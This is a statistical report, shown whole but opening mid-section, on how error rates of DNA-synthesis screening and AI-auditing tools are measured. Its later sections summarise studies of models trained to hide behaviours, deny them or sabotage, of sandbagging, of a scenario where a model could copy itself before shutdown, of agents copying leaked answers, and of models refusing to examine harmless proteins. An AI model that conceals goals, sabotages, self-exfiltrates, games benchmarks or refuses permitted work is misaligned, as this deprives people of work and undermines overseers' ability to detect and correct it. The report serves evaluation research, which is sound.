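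- One fragment came from a gene that helps *Francisella* survive inside its host. Versions of the gene occur in many bacteria, where they do routine chemical work, so one tool treated it as harmless.
- One fragment also occurs in four bacteria that NIST's database lacked because their genomes were incomplete. One tool counted them as unregulated and passed the fragment. A different classification scheme assigns the same four bacteria to a regulated species.

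In cases like these, it isn't clear that the tool was wrong. The comparison doesn't report how many misses had each cause, so a reader can't subtract the debatable ones from tool E's 24 misses. NIST also looked closely only at sequences where at least one tool disagreed with its label. If NIST had labelled a hazard harmless and all six tools had passed it, the error would have been counted as a correct result.

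For the same reason, the majority vote of the tools, which matched NIST's label on every sequence, is weaker support for the labels than it seems. The developers work from the same government guidance and partly from the same public databases, and some had taken part in exercises to align their definitions. A version of one tool from before those exercises misclassified 138 sequences that none of the six current tools got wrong. Its sensitivity was already high, so the later improvement was mainly a reduction in false alarms. That reduction is useful to providers, but it came from agreeing on definitions and is not evidence that the tool is better at recognising dangerous DNA.

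The false alarms depended heavily on which harmless organisms NIST chose. *E. coli* K-12, a laboratory strain with disease-causing relatives, supplied 50 of the 500 blanks. Of those 50, 17 (34%) were flagged by at least one tool, compared with 16 of the other 450 (under 4%). A provider whose customers order a lot of *E. coli* DNA should therefore expect more false alarms than the table indicates. The 500 blanks also carry less information than 500 unrelated sequences would, because they come from only ten genomes.

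### The monthly test and its pass marks

In January 2025, EBRC reported that providers had no way to measure how well their screening performed. *Practical Questions for Securing Nucleic Acid Synthesis* reports that an industry consortium audited its members' screening, but only when they joined. NIST could not reuse its first set of sequences as a blind test because it had published them with their labels (NIST, 2025).

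*Biosecurity for Synthetic Nucleic Acid Sequences* describes a monthly test that NIST began in August 2025. Three partner organisations give DNA synthesis providers 1,000 sequences, of which 200 are hazardous, 200 are harmless and 600 are ungraded. The ungraded sequences hide which ones are graded and let NIST try out items for later tests. The provider labels each sequence "flag" or "no flag" and returns the answers for scoring. To pass, it needs a sensitivity above 0.95 and an accuracy above 0.75.

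As of July 2026, the median sensitivity was 0.9675 and the median accuracy was 0.9788. NIST's page still listed those figures in October. They correspond to 193.5 of 200 hazards detected and 391.5 of 400 answers correct (a median can fall halfway between two counts), so NIST evidently calculates accuracy over the 400 graded items. A provider that scored the median on both measures would have missed six or seven hazards and raised about two false alarms.

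The pass marks allow much worse performance. A sensitivity above 0.95 requires at least 191 hits, and an accuracy above 0.75 requires at least 301 correct answers. A provider with 191 hits therefore needs to clear only 110 harmless sequences and can flag the other 90, a false-alarm rate of 45%. With all 200 hits, it can flag 99 and still pass.

No provider could work that way for long, because tools flag under 5% of sequences in a typical stream of orders. NIST put sensitivity first because a missed hazardous sequence could be shipped to a customer nobody has checked, and it chose targets that all six tools could already meet. But without a tight limit on false alarms, a provider can meet the sensitivity target just by lowering its alarm threshold.

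A tool that just passes, with 191 hits and 90 false alarms, has a d′ of about 1.8. If its scores for hazardous and harmless sequences follow normal distributions with equal variance, as standard signal detection theory assumes, it would catch only about 31% of the hazards at a threshold that flags 1% of harmless sequences. Providers run the test themselves, and the procedure NIST describes doesn't confirm that they screen customers' orders with the same settings, including the threshold.

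A separate limit on the false-alarm rate would remove most of this slack. All six tools in the earlier comparison had false-alarm rates below 4%. If the limit were 5%, or 10 of the 200 harmless sequences, a provider with 191 hits would need an accuracy of at least 95.25%. The median provider would still pass comfortably.

### What 200 hazards can and cannot establish

Even for a provider using its normal settings, a single month's result depends partly on luck. The table gives the chance of at least 191 hits, assuming the provider has few enough false alarms to pass and the trials are independent.

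| True sensitivity | Passes in a given month | Passes at least once in 12 months | Passes all 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.4% | 4% | under 0.01% |
| 93% | 10% | 72% | under 0.01% |
| 95% | 45% | over 99.9% | under 0.01% |
| 96.75% | 88% | over 99.9% | 22% |
| 98% | 99% | over 99.9% | 91% |

A provider with a true sensitivity of 93% passes the test about one month in ten, and one whose true sensitivity equals the reported median fails about one month in eight. The test is good at identifying a provider that misses a tenth of the hazards but poor at distinguishing 93% sensitivity from 97%, even though a provider at 93% misses more than twice as many hazards as one at 97%.

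Whether a provider qualifies therefore depends heavily on how the results are used. If one pass a year were enough, the 93% provider would usually qualify. If a provider had to pass every month, most providers at the median would fail at least once. Pooling three months would work better than either rule, because with 600 hazards and the same 95% mark, the 93% provider would pass about 2% of the time and the median provider more than 98%.

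A pass also doesn't show with 95% confidence that the true sensitivity is above 95%. To show that, a provider would need at least 196 hits in one month. With 191 hits, the one-sided upper bound on its miss rate is 7.7%.

These bounds are too narrow if the hazards resemble one another, as toxins from the same animal family did in Hasan's test of CRC-Screen. In NIST's first set, the candidate viral fragments started 50 letters apart, so two neighbours could share 150 of their 200 letters. If the monthly sets contain such overlapping fragments, 200 hazards count as fewer than 200 independent trials.

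The median covers only the providers that chose to submit results, and providers with poor screening have the least reason to submit them. It also doesn't show how far the worst results fall below it.

More trials of the same kind would not make up for missing types of hazard. The first set contained only bacterial and viral hazards, so it couldn't show how the tools handle fungal genes, which Wheeler and colleagues' four tools often left undecided. NIST now uses feedback from providers to remove sequences that turn out not to be dangerous. This corrects labelling errors, but if the feedback mostly concerns sequences recorded as misses, it will tend to make the providers' screening look better than it is.

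Passing a test also doesn't show that a screening tool will detect new kinds of hazard. The Hindustan Times article *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable* reports that a study published in October 2025 found screening software was less sensitive to some AI-designed sequences, and that screening companies issued updates before the study appeared.

The length of the test sequences matters too. NIST's test uses fragments of 200 letters, while US policy is moving to a minimum of 50. All six tools can screen sequences that short, but their error rates at 200 letters don't show how accurate they are at 50. A shorter fragment contains less evidence of where it came from and is more likely to also occur in a harmless relative. In the six-tool comparison, one tool flagged a harmless viral fragment because a stretch of 63 letters resembled part of a regulated virus. NIST is working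 on a revised set of 50-letter sequences, which it had not released when it updated its page on 1 October 2026.

### Twelve live orders

A test file skips the step where a provider decides whether to trust the customer. NIST saw this step when it ordered DNA for its own use. In June 2025, it ordered three plasmids (small rings of DNA) containing fragments of the viruses that cause mpox and smallpox, to use in checking diagnostic tests. The provider flagged the smallpox sequence and asked NIST for more information. NIST then placed the same order with other providers, as plasmids, loose fragments or both.

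Of twelve orders, three went through without follow-up. It would be easy to report this as a miss rate of 25%, but NIST gives three possible explanations, which would count quite differently:

| Possible explanation | What it would mean for a miss rate |
|---|---|
| The provider didn't screen for sequences of concern | No tool examined the order, so there is no result to score |
| The provider screened the order and judged it safe | A miss if the fragments count as hazardous, a correct pass if they don't |
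| The provider flagged the order but recognised NIST as a legitimate customer | A hit |

NIST does not say how many orders fall under each explanation, so the tools could have missed anywhere from zero to three. Even if they missed all three, the exact confidence interval for a miss rate of 3 out of 12 is about 5% to 57%.

The other nine orders aren't clearly hits either. NIST reports "some degree of follow-up" on each, but its diagram of the orders shows technical problems as well as biosecurity flags, so some of the follow-up may have been unrelated to the smallpox sequence.

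All twelve orders contained essentially the same material, so placing more of them would not give a miss rate for hazards in general. They test different providers on one hazard, whereas the monthly test gives each provider many different hazards. There were no blank orders, so the results cannot show how often these providers question harmless ones. NIST was a legitimate customer, so sending it the DNA was not a security failure.

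The exercise showed that providers handle the same order in very different ways. To measure error rates in a repeat exercise, NIST would need each provider's record of whether its software flagged the order and why staff released it. It would also need to include some orders from customers who should fail the check.

### What the rules require in late 2026

The White House tightened US rules on 5 November 2026 by issuing the National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* sets out the main requirements. (NTI, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, helped create one of the six tools that NIST compared.) Anyone who receives federal money for life-science research will have to buy synthetic DNA and RNA from approved suppliers. To be approved, a supplier must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides with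 software that NIST has verified, check who its customers are and report flagged orders. The policy takes full effect in October 2027. Researchers who violate it can lose federal funding for up to five years.

The 2024 framework relied mainly on suppliers to declare their own compliance, as CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* explains. NIST will now write the standards, verify the software, and test screeners and suppliers by trying to get hazardous orders past them.

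NTI's summary of the policy includes no maximum miss rate or false-alarm rate. Any such number would presumably come from the standards that NIST has yet to write. Until then, the monthly test's pass marks are the closest thing to an official error limit, but they would be a weak limit if NIST adopted them unchanged.

NIST will also maintain the list of sequences of concern and the method for identifying them, so the definition behind the test labels may change. A change was already due under the 2024 framework, in which providers were to begin flagging sequences by their function, whether or not they resemble a listed sequence, from 13 October 2026. Eleven days before that date, the promised guidance had not appeared, as Ram (2026) pointed out in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook*. A provider's sensitivity under the old definition may be a poor guide to its sensitivity under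 a new one, even if its software stays the same.

The policy does not cover privately funded buyers. Two bills before Congress, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197, could extend screening to them. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) describes parallel efforts in the United Kingdom, the European Union and New Zealand.

Outside government, *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets a numerical target of having 90% of providers correctly identify sequences of concern in realistic trials by 2030. Because this figure is a share of providers, it doesn't specify how many sequences a provider may miss and still count among the 90%.

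NIST may struggle to produce better numbers quickly. Its duties under the policy depend on available funding, and Drew Endy of Stanford University doubts that the money will match the workload, according to a Chinese news report based on coverage in *Science* (王, 2026, *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*).

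## Tools that audit AI systems and their records

To find out whether an AI system misbehaves, an evaluator can examine its transcripts, each of which records one task, or audit the whole model. There are thousands of transcripts, so a tester can sample them much as they would sample DNA orders. Models with a known hidden behaviour are costly to make, so a test may include a few dozen at most.

A scanner's error rates for individual transcripts differ from its error rates for whole models. Suppose an auditor collects 2,100 transcripts from each of two models and runs a scanner that flags 1% of harmless ones. A clean model will produce about 21 flags. A model that misbehaves in 1% of its transcripts will produce about 31 if the scanner catches half of the bad transcripts. Since both models produce flags, the auditor needs a second alarm threshold for the model as a whole, and clean models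 to set it.

### Scanning transcripts for benchmark flaws

The scanners that Mohl and colleagues built look for flaws in benchmarks, the standard sets of tasks on which developers compare AI agents. Each of the four flaw types can make an agent look better or worse than it is:

| Flaw | Example |
|---|---|
| The agent could access the answer | An agent asked to fix a software bug found the official fix in the project's history and copied it, comments included |
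| A tool failed | A software package was missing |
| Guessing was enough | An agent reported a p-value as "<0.05" without completing the analysis |
| The answer format was unclear | "Light blue" counted as wrong because the expected answer was "blue" |

Two language models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, served as scanners and used the same prompts. They graded on the same 0-to-3 scale as the human reviewers, and a grade of 2 or more counted as a flaw. On the development transcripts, also counting a grade of 1 as a flaw would have raised GPT-5.4's sensitivity to accessible answers from 53% to 59% and its false-alarm rate from 7% to 23%.

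Mohl and colleagues planted some flaws while developing the scanners but tested the final versions only on flaws that occurred naturally. A flaw planted in a task may not appear in the transcript. When they gave agents the official solution, the agents often ignored it and did the work honestly, sometimes failing, so a scanner had little to find.

### Sampling flagged and unflagged transcripts

Natural flaws are rare, so a random sample would have contained few of them. Mohl and colleagues instead grouped the transcripts by benchmark and by whether a scanner had flagged them, and aimed to have people review 25 flagged and 25 unflagged transcripts from each benchmark. This finds more flaws for the same effort but over-represents flagged transcripts. To correct for that, they weighted each reviewed transcript by the number of transcripts it represented, as in the document searches, a method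 called inverse-probability weighting.

In this invented example, a scanner flags 50 of a benchmark's 500 transcripts:

| Group | Transcripts | Reviewed | Flawed among those reviewed | Weight | Estimated flawed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 50 | 25 | 20 | 2 | 40 |
| Not flagged | 450 | 25 | 1 | 18 | 18 |

Weighting the results lowers the scanner's detection rate from an apparent 95% (20 of 21 flaws) to 69% (40 of 58). It also lowers the false-alarm rate from 17% (5 of 29 sound transcripts) to 2% (10 of 442).

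The weighted sensitivity depends heavily on the single flaw found among the unflagged transcripts. It would be 53% if reviewers had found two flaws and 100% if they had found none. But even a sample of 25 with no flaws is compatible with a flaw rate of up to 11%, or about 51 of the 450 unflagged transcripts. The scanner's true sensitivity could then be as low as 44%.

Weighting also made a large difference in the real study. GPT-5.4 flagged 14 of the 20 transcripts (70%) that reviewers confirmed as having an unclear answer format, but its weighted sensitivity was 25% because the average missed transcript represented about seven times as many transcripts as the average flagged one.

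### What the scanners caught

The table gives the weighted results, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. Each false-alarm rate is one minus the specificity that Mohl and colleagues report. Under "Either", a transcript counts as flagged if at least one of the two scanners flagged it.

| Flaw (number confirmed) | Scanner | Sensitivity | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer accessible (62) | GPT-5.4 | 70% (58–84%) | 16% (14–18%) |
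| | Sonnet 4.6 | 42% (33–53%) | 5% (3–7%) |
| | Either | 75% (63–88%) | 20% (18–23%) |
| Format unclear (20) | GPT-5.4 | 25% (13–51%) | 3% (2–4%) |
| | Sonnet 4.6 | 45% (27–70%) | 11% (9–13%) |
| | Either | 61% (40–89%) | 13% (11–14%) |
| Guessing enough (19) | GPT-5.4 | 93% (80–100%) | 14% (8–20%) |
| | Sonnet 4.6 | 44% (29–64%) | 6% (2–11%) |
| | Either | 93% (79–100%) | 17% (11–23%) |
| Tool failed (10) | GPT-5.4 | 74% (42–100%) | 11% (10–12%) |
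| | Sonnet 4.6 | 17% (0–46%) | 8% (7–9%) |
| | Either | 78% (45–100%) | 17% (15–18%) |

GPT-5.4 caught far more accessible answers than Sonnet 4.6, mostly because it flagged more readily. By the simple formula, d′ is about 1.5 for GPT-5.4 and 1.4 for Sonnet 4.6. Their d′ values for unclear formats are also close. GPT-5.4 does seem better at recognising guessable tasks (d′ of 2.6 against 1.4) and tool failures (1.9 against 0.5), but these figures are rough because there were so few confirmed flaws.

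Flagging a transcript when either scanner flags it raises both sensitivity and the false-alarm rate. For accessible answers, d′ stays at about 1.5, so adding the second scanner did little more than lowering GPT-5.4's threshold could have done. The pair clearly beat both single scanners only for unclear formats, with a d′ of 1.4 against 1.2 and 1.1. Mohl and colleagues also tried averaging the two grades and rounding down, which cut false alarms to 2–4% but caught only 10–52% of flaws.

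In almost all cases, the scanners were more likely to flag transcripts that people graded as more severe. The main exception was Sonnet 4.6 on tool failures. The grades combine how clear a flaw is with whether it affects the result. A 1 means that the evidence is inconclusive, a 2 means that the flaw is clear but doesn't seem to affect the result, and a 3 means that the flaw is clear and does affect it.

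The reviewers could see the scanners' output when they graded the test transcripts. A scanner's explanation can help a person notice a flaw in a long transcript, but when no scanner has flagged anything, the person may look less carefully. This mild form of verification bias may make the sensitivities in the table too high. Mohl and colleagues acknowledge that the human graders may have missed some flaws.

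The false alarms often occurred when a scanner flagged an intended part of a benchmark. In Tau2-bench, an agent serves a simulated customer, and GPT-5.4 gave the highest severity grade to a transcript in which the customer supplied an order number, as if this leaked the answer. In CVE-Bench, agents are supposed to search for hidden information, and the scanners flagged almost every transcript as having accessible answers. A false-alarm rate averaged over several benchmarks may therefore be a poor guide to the rate on a new one.

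Mohl and colleagues wanted about 100 confirmed flaws of each type. If a scanner caught 85 of 100, the exact confidence interval for its sensitivity would run from about 76% to 91%. But at a prevalence of 10%, reviewers would have to read about 1,000 randomly chosen transcripts to find 100 flaws. Even with sampling that favoured flagged transcripts, reviewers confirmed only 10 to 62 flaws of each type, which is why the study's intervals are so wide.

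### How many clean transcripts rule out a flaw

A benchmark's owner may want to show that fewer than 5% of its transcripts have a flaw. If a share *p* of transcripts is flawed, a scanner with sensitivity *s* will find a flaw in a share *ps*. Putting *ps* into the earlier zero-miss formula gives the number of clean transcripts that the owner needs for 95% confidence:

*n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *ps*)

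The formula assumes that people check every flag and reject the false alarms. With *p* at 5%, the numbers are:

| Sensitivity | Clean transcripts needed | Basis for the sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 59 | a reader who never misses a flaw |
| 93% | 63 | GPT-5.4 on guessing |
| 80% | 74 | Mohl and colleagues' cautious assumption for people |
| 74% | 80 | GPT-5.4 on tool failures |
| 50% | 119 | their cautious assumption for scanners |
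| 25% | 239 | GPT-5.4 on unclear formats |
| 17% | 351 | Sonnet 4.6 on tool failures |

The 50% assumption was too high. Sonnet 4.6 fell below 50% on all four flaw types, and GPT-5.4 fell below it on unclear formats.

An owner should also allow for uncertainty in the sensitivity. For GPT-5.4 on tool failures, the lower bound of the interval is 42%, which would require 142 clean transcripts instead of 80. For Sonnet 4.6 on the same flaw, the lower bound is zero, so the scanner may be unable to detect the flaw at all, and no number of clean transcripts can rule it out.

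Transcripts from one benchmark are rarely independent, because several agents may attempt the same task or several tasks may share a template. Treating them as independent usually makes the intervals too narrow, as with Kwon's repeated reviews of the same files, so the owner needs more transcripts. Mohl and colleagues suggest that it can also make the intervals too wide.

### Auditing whole models

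Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes an early test with a single model. Researchers trained a version of Claude to exploit errors in the AI system that scores answers during training. One such error was scoring recipes higher when they contained chocolate, so the model would add chocolate even to an omelette. Four teams investigated the model without knowing about the training, and three worked out what it was doing, the best of them in 90 minutes of one researcher's time. The fourth team was the only one without access to the training data.

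A success rate of 3 out of 4 has an exact confidence interval of 19% to 99%, and it only measures how well teams do on this model. Anthropic advises against drawing strong conclusions from the teams' relative performance. The exercise gave Anthropic's researchers practice and ideas for techniques to develop.

Testers can plant a behaviour in an AI system so that they have a known answer to score an audit against. Human auditors can't repeat an audit once they have learned that answer, so later tests used AI agents, which can start each audit without knowing it. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that one agent found 7 of 10 planted behaviours (exact 95% confidence interval 35% to 93%).

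*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger test, with 14 planted behaviours such as flattering users, inventing citations about AI safety and subtly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests. Each behaviour appears in four models trained in different ways, making 56 models in total. All are versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, and the researchers trained them not to admit the behaviour when asked.

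An investigator agent, built on Claude Haiku 4.5, questions each model and submits up to ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. A second language model counts the audit as a success if any guess captures the planted behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues tested the agent with 13 sets of tools and ran it 16 times per model with each set, or 896 audits per set. The table shows six of the 13 sets.

| Tools | Success rate |
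|---|---|
| An assistant model writes many varied texts for the audited model to continue | 58.0% |
| An assistant model sets up conversations, and the audited model writes the user's next message | 53.2% |
| An assistant model writes questions and the opening words of the replies | 51.6% |
| Ordinary chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat plus summaries from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| Chat plus changes to the model's activations meant to make it more honest | 22.3% |

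The success rate also depended on how the researchers trained the audited model. Averaged across tools, it was 51.3% for the easiest of the four types and 22.2% for the hardest. On the hardest type, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points, and most did worse than chat. Sheshadri and colleagues say that nobody knows which type best represents future models, so developers should test auditing tools on many types.

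The averages also hide large differences between behaviours. With ordinary chat, the agent recognised a model that withholds information to protect animals in 60 of 64 audits, but one that defers to users who are wrong in only 17. With Petri's summaries, it recognised the first in 37 audits and the second in 41. Petri lowered the overall success rate but more than doubled it for the second behaviour, so a developer who chose tools by their average would discard a useful one. Because results vary so much between behaviours, the effective sample size for predicting success on a new behaviour is closer to 14 than to 896, the number of audits.

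### Audits without blanks

AuditBench reports success rates but no false-alarm rate, because all 56 of its models have a planted behaviour. The agent's instructions state that a behaviour is definitely there and encourage it to submit close to ten guesses if the evidence supports that many. Wrong guesses carry no penalty. An agent given the same instructions and a model with no planted behaviour would probably also submit several guesses, all of them false alarms.

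If a test has no blanks and no penalty for wrong guesses, an auditor can score well without examining any models. The agent didn't have the list of 14 behaviours, but a program that did could submit the same ten for every model. It would succeed on 10/14 of the models, or 71%, which is higher than the best tool's success rate in the study.

The study does contain signs of false alarms. When the agent changed models' activations to make them more honest, the models often reported faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted effort on those faults. That may be one reason for the 22.3%. In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (Prasanna, Tay and Westover, 2026), an unmodified model pressed to name a hidden goal sometimes invented one that partly matched a behaviour from AuditBench.

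Adding the original Llama model as a blank would help, but Sheshadri and colleagues point out that it may have undesirable habits of its own. Whether reporting one of these counts as a hit or a false alarm would depend on how the tester defines the hazard, as it did for Lindsey's random patterns. The planted models must also have no unintended behavior that gives them away. Because of a mistake in the training data, some of the AuditBench models wrote the user's next message after finishing their own reply. Sheshadri and colleagues found this in about 20% of the audit transcripts they checked, then retrained the affected models and repeated the experiments. If the test had included clean models, an auditor could have identified many of the planted ones from this behavior alone.

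In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work, without teaching them to hide it, and added two benign models as blanks. For each model, an automated agent produced about 2,100 transcripts, and a human auditor had two hours to decide which models were saboteurs. The auditor put the chance of sabotage above 97% for each of the three saboteurs and below 50% for each benign model, so any alarm threshold between 50% and 97% would have flagged all three saboteurs and neither benign model.

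Tossing a coin for each model would get all five right only once in 32 tries, so the result is good evidence that the audit can detect open sabotage. But five models are too few to estimate the error rates precisely. The audit raised no false alarms on the two clean models and caught all three that sabotaged, yet its true false-alarm rate could be as high as 78% and its miss rate as high as 63%.

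The automated agent's own summary and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. Its verdicts on individual transcripts were almost always right, but averaging over thousands of transcripts, many of which showed minor misbehaviour, hid the evidence. The human found the other two by reading the highest-scoring transcripts.

The two benign models used as blanks made the task harder because they misbehaved more than Anthropic's publicly released Claude models. Treutlein and colleagues say that if the benign models had behaved as well as the released ones, average scores would have been enough to identify all three saboteurs. The same agent would then have looked like a much better detector.

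An audit can use far more blanks if testing a model takes few resources. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) describes a statistical check for sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability. Its threshold flags 10% of 171 models that the study treats as genuine. In one setting, the check flagged 10 of 11 runs in the "targeted" group but only 2 of 11 in the "uniform" group. Knowing the false-alarm rate, a reader can tell that the second result is close to useless, because the check would flag about one of 11 genuine models.

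### What "this audit found nothing" supports

The agent in AuditBench always has to look for something to report, so "found nothing" isn't one of its normal results. To use it on a new model, a developer would have to set an alarm threshold, for example by ignoring the agent's low-confidence guesses. The threshold would change the agent's success rate, so the developer would have to measure that rate again.

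We generously assume that the success rates stay the same and that 10% of new models have a hidden behaviour like one of the 14. The table shows the chance that a model has such a behaviour after an audit finds nothing.

| Audit's sensitivity | No false alarms | 20% false alarms | 50% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 58.0% (best tool) | 4.5% | 5.5% | 8.5% |
| 35.5% (ordinary chat) | 6.7% | 8.2% | 12.5% |
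| 22.2% (hardest type of model, average tool) | 8.0% | 9.8% | 14.7% |

At best, a clean audit lowers the estimated risk by a little more than half. If the audit flags clean models more often than hazardous ones, as in two of the cells on the right, a clean result slightly raises the estimated risk. The missing false-alarm rate therefore matters even to someone who only cares about models that pass.

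Repeating the audit might help, but the average success rate isn't enough to tell how much. If the agent had a 35.5% chance of finding each behaviour, six independent audits would find any given behaviour 93% of the time. If it always found the same five of the 14 behaviours and never found the other nine, the average would be about the same, but repeating the audit would add nothing. The real results lie somewhere between these two cases. Each repeat also produces up to ten more guesses for someone to check.

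A clean result is most informative about behaviours that the audit usually finds. Using only ordinary chat, the agent reliably identified models that flatter users or promote themselves, because they do so in everyday replies. It rarely identified a model that gives Anthropic researchers only positive feedback, because that model behaves normally with an auditor who never claims to work at Anthropic, however long the conversation lasts.

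AuditBench does not measure success rates for kinds of behaviour outside its 14. Even if an audit found all 14 every time, the 95% upper confidence limit on the share of kinds it misses would be 19%. That limit assumes the 14 are a random sample of the kinds that matter, but Sheshadri and colleagues chose them, and nobody has a complete list to sample from.

It is also unclear whether hidden behaviours that arise by accident would be easier or harder to find than planted ones. Sheshadri and colleagues note that narrow training like theirs changes a small part of a model in ways researchers can often detect, so their models may be easier to audit than ones whose bad behaviour developed more diffusely. But they say further work on the agent and its tools would probably raise the success rates. They also warn that their main results come from a single base model.

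A clean result can also mean that the model didn't notice its chance to misbehave. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes audits that give a model a task and a separate opportunity to weaken the controls on it. In one scenario, a model could copy itself elsewhere before a shutdown. Several models scored zero, but the transcripts showed that they hadn't noticed the shutdown would interrupt their work and never considered copying themselves. Their scores don't show what they would do if they noticed.

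## What a report of error rates should state

People who read that an audit found nothing, or that a tool catches 95% of hazards, can rarely repeat the test, so they depend on the published report. Each detail the report omits can lead them to make a particular mistake.

### The details and the mistakes they prevent

| The report should state | Otherwise a reader may |
|---|---|
| What counts as a hazard, with borderline cases | compare two tools that look for different things |
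| The tool's version, settings and alarm threshold, and the test date | apply the rates to a tool that behaves differently |
| Where the catch trials and blanks came from | expect the tool to catch real hazards as often as crude planted ones |
| How many of each there were, and how many the tool flagged | have no way to check the rates or work out others |
| An interval for each rate, and what counts as one independent trial | read no misses in 30 trials as a miss rate of zero |
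| Results for each kind of hazard | overlook a kind that the tool hardly ever catches |
| Prevalence in use | expect most flags to be correct |
| How often the tool gave no answer, and how the tester counted this | credit the tool with judgements it never made |
| Who ran the test, who paid for it and who saw the labels | take a developer's own test for an independent one |

Readers can easily attribute an error rate to the wrong version of a tool. *BioFirewall* (Mahaboob Ali, Delhibabu and Nelson, 2026) describes a program that screens plans for editing the human genome. One of the program's checks looks for toxic proteins, and the paper reports a classifier that caught 72% of toxins at a false-alarm rate of 1.1%. The released program uses a different classifier, with a smaller model and a simpler scoring rule. The paper explains this in its account of the methods, but someone who read only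 the abstract would expect the released program to catch 72% of toxins.

An online service's error rates can change overnight. Tuzhykov sent 443 test cases to the fraud-screening service on 12 October 2026 and sent them again, unchanged, the next day, when a new release was running. Sensitivity rose from 90.0% to 97.3%, and the false-alarm rate from 2.2% to 3.1%. Two runs on the older release had differed by less than a percentage point. Tuzhykov could tell the releases apart because the service gives an identifier at the start of every run.

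Medical journals have long asked for most of the details in the table. Their checklist for studies of diagnostic tests, STARD, dates from 2003 and has had 30 items since its 2015 revision. Researchers who follow it state the cut-off for a positive result and whether they chose it in advance, whether the people who read the test knew the true diagnosis, and how they handled unclear or missing results. They report the counts of test results against true diagnoses, with confidence intervals for the rates. They also describe how severe the disease was in patients who had it and what other conditions the rest had. For a screening tool, the equivalent details are how strong the hazards are and how closely the blanks resemble them.

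STARD-AI, a 2025 extension of STARD for tests that use AI, adds or changes 18 items, mostly about the data, the AI tool and differences in accuracy between groups of patients.

Neither checklist fully fits AI screening. A diagnostic study usually recruits patients whom doctors suspect of having the disease, so its positive cases are real. A tester who plants hazards has to explain who made them and why real hazards should be as easy to detect. Some people who send hazardous items also choose ones that the tool will miss, whereas patients don't choose their disease. A screening report should therefore state whether anyone tried to evade the tool, and how hard they tried.

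### When the tool gives no answer

Language models sometimes refuse to examine an item, and calls to them sometimes fail. The tester then has to decide how to count an item that the model neither flagged nor passed.

Mahaboob Ali and colleagues asked language models to screen 100 proteins that a public database labels as toxins and 100 harmless ones. Claude Opus 4.8 refused to examine 71 of the toxins and flagged 11 of the other 29, so its sensitivity was 38% on the toxins it examined and 11% on all 100. It also refused 18 of the harmless proteins and flagged none of the other 82. If refusals count as flags, its sensitivity is 82% and its false-alarm rate is 18%.

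The table shows the effect on three of the five models. Each of the last three columns gives sensitivity first and the false-alarm rate second.

| Model | No answer on toxins / harmless | Non-answers left out | Counted as let through | Counted as flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 71 / 18 | 38% / 0% | 11% / 0% | 82% / 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 57 / 37 | 5% / 0% | 2% / 0% | 59% / 37% |
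| DeepSeek-v4-flash | 31 / 34 | 78% / 18% | 54% / 12% | 85% / 46% |

Leaving out non-answers can distort error rates when the non-answers are related to the hazard. Opus refused to examine toxins about four times as often as harmless proteins, so the 29 toxins it did examine are unlikely to be typical and may be the ones that looked least suspicious. DeepSeek never refused. Its non-answers were failed calls and calls that the testers never made, and they affected toxins and harmless proteins about equally. Leaving them out is easier to defend, although nobody recorded why most of them are missing.

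For users of a screening system, the right way to count a non-answer depends on what the system does next. If it holds the item for review, the non-answer is a flag, which is a false alarm if the item is harmless. If it lets the item through, a non-answer on a hazardous item is a miss. A non-answer should count as neither a flag nor a miss only if it would not happen in use, for example because the test computer lost its connection and the live system would have retried. The tester should still report the number of such non-answers separately for hazardous and harmless items.

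A researcher testing whether a model can recognise toxins should not count refusals as correct answers. Mahaboob Ali and colleagues point out that a refusal reflects the model's policy and doesn't show that the model assessed the protein. A company that holds every refused item still benefits from the refusals, but the model's developer may change when the model refuses. In a second run on 362 harmless proteins, which included the original 100, Opus refused only 24. Unless the original 100 were unusual, its behaviour had changed between the runs.

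Some replies contain no readable verdict. The scoring program counted these as letting the protein through, and the testers didn't record how many there were in the first run. So a reader can't tell how many of Claude Haiku 4.5's 99 misses on 100 toxins were real decisions. The second run suggests that most were, because Haiku let through all 482 toxins and usually gave reasons specific to the protein. It often mistook the toxins for defensins, which are proteins that fight microbes.

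A refusal can reasonably count as a success in one test and a failure in another. In OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), the tests of disallowed content check only that the model produced nothing unsafe, so a refusal passes. In a test of social bias, a refusal counts as wrong when the question gave the model enough information to answer.

### Errors per rule and errors per action

A rate also depends on what the tester counts as one item. Coding agents can delete files, publish code and send messages, so some companies check each proposed action against a list of rules before it runs. *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents* (Beno, 2026) tested 24 models as checkers. (Beno's company, Agent Approve, makes such a system.) Each model judged every action against 23 rules for hazards, such as permanent deletion of data. One set of instructions defined each rule in one sentence,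 and another added examples and counterexamples.

The results for a model called Jev 1.14 look very different when counted by rule and by action:

| What the rate counts | Definitions only | With examples |
|---|---|---|
| Rules wrongly flagged, of all that did not apply | 2.49% | 0.83% |
| Harmless actions interrupted | 30.6% (77 of 252) | 4.8% (12 of 252) |
| Rules missed, of all that applied | 10.7% | 1.8% |
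| Hazardous actions on which every applicable rule was missed | 3.1% | 1.3% |

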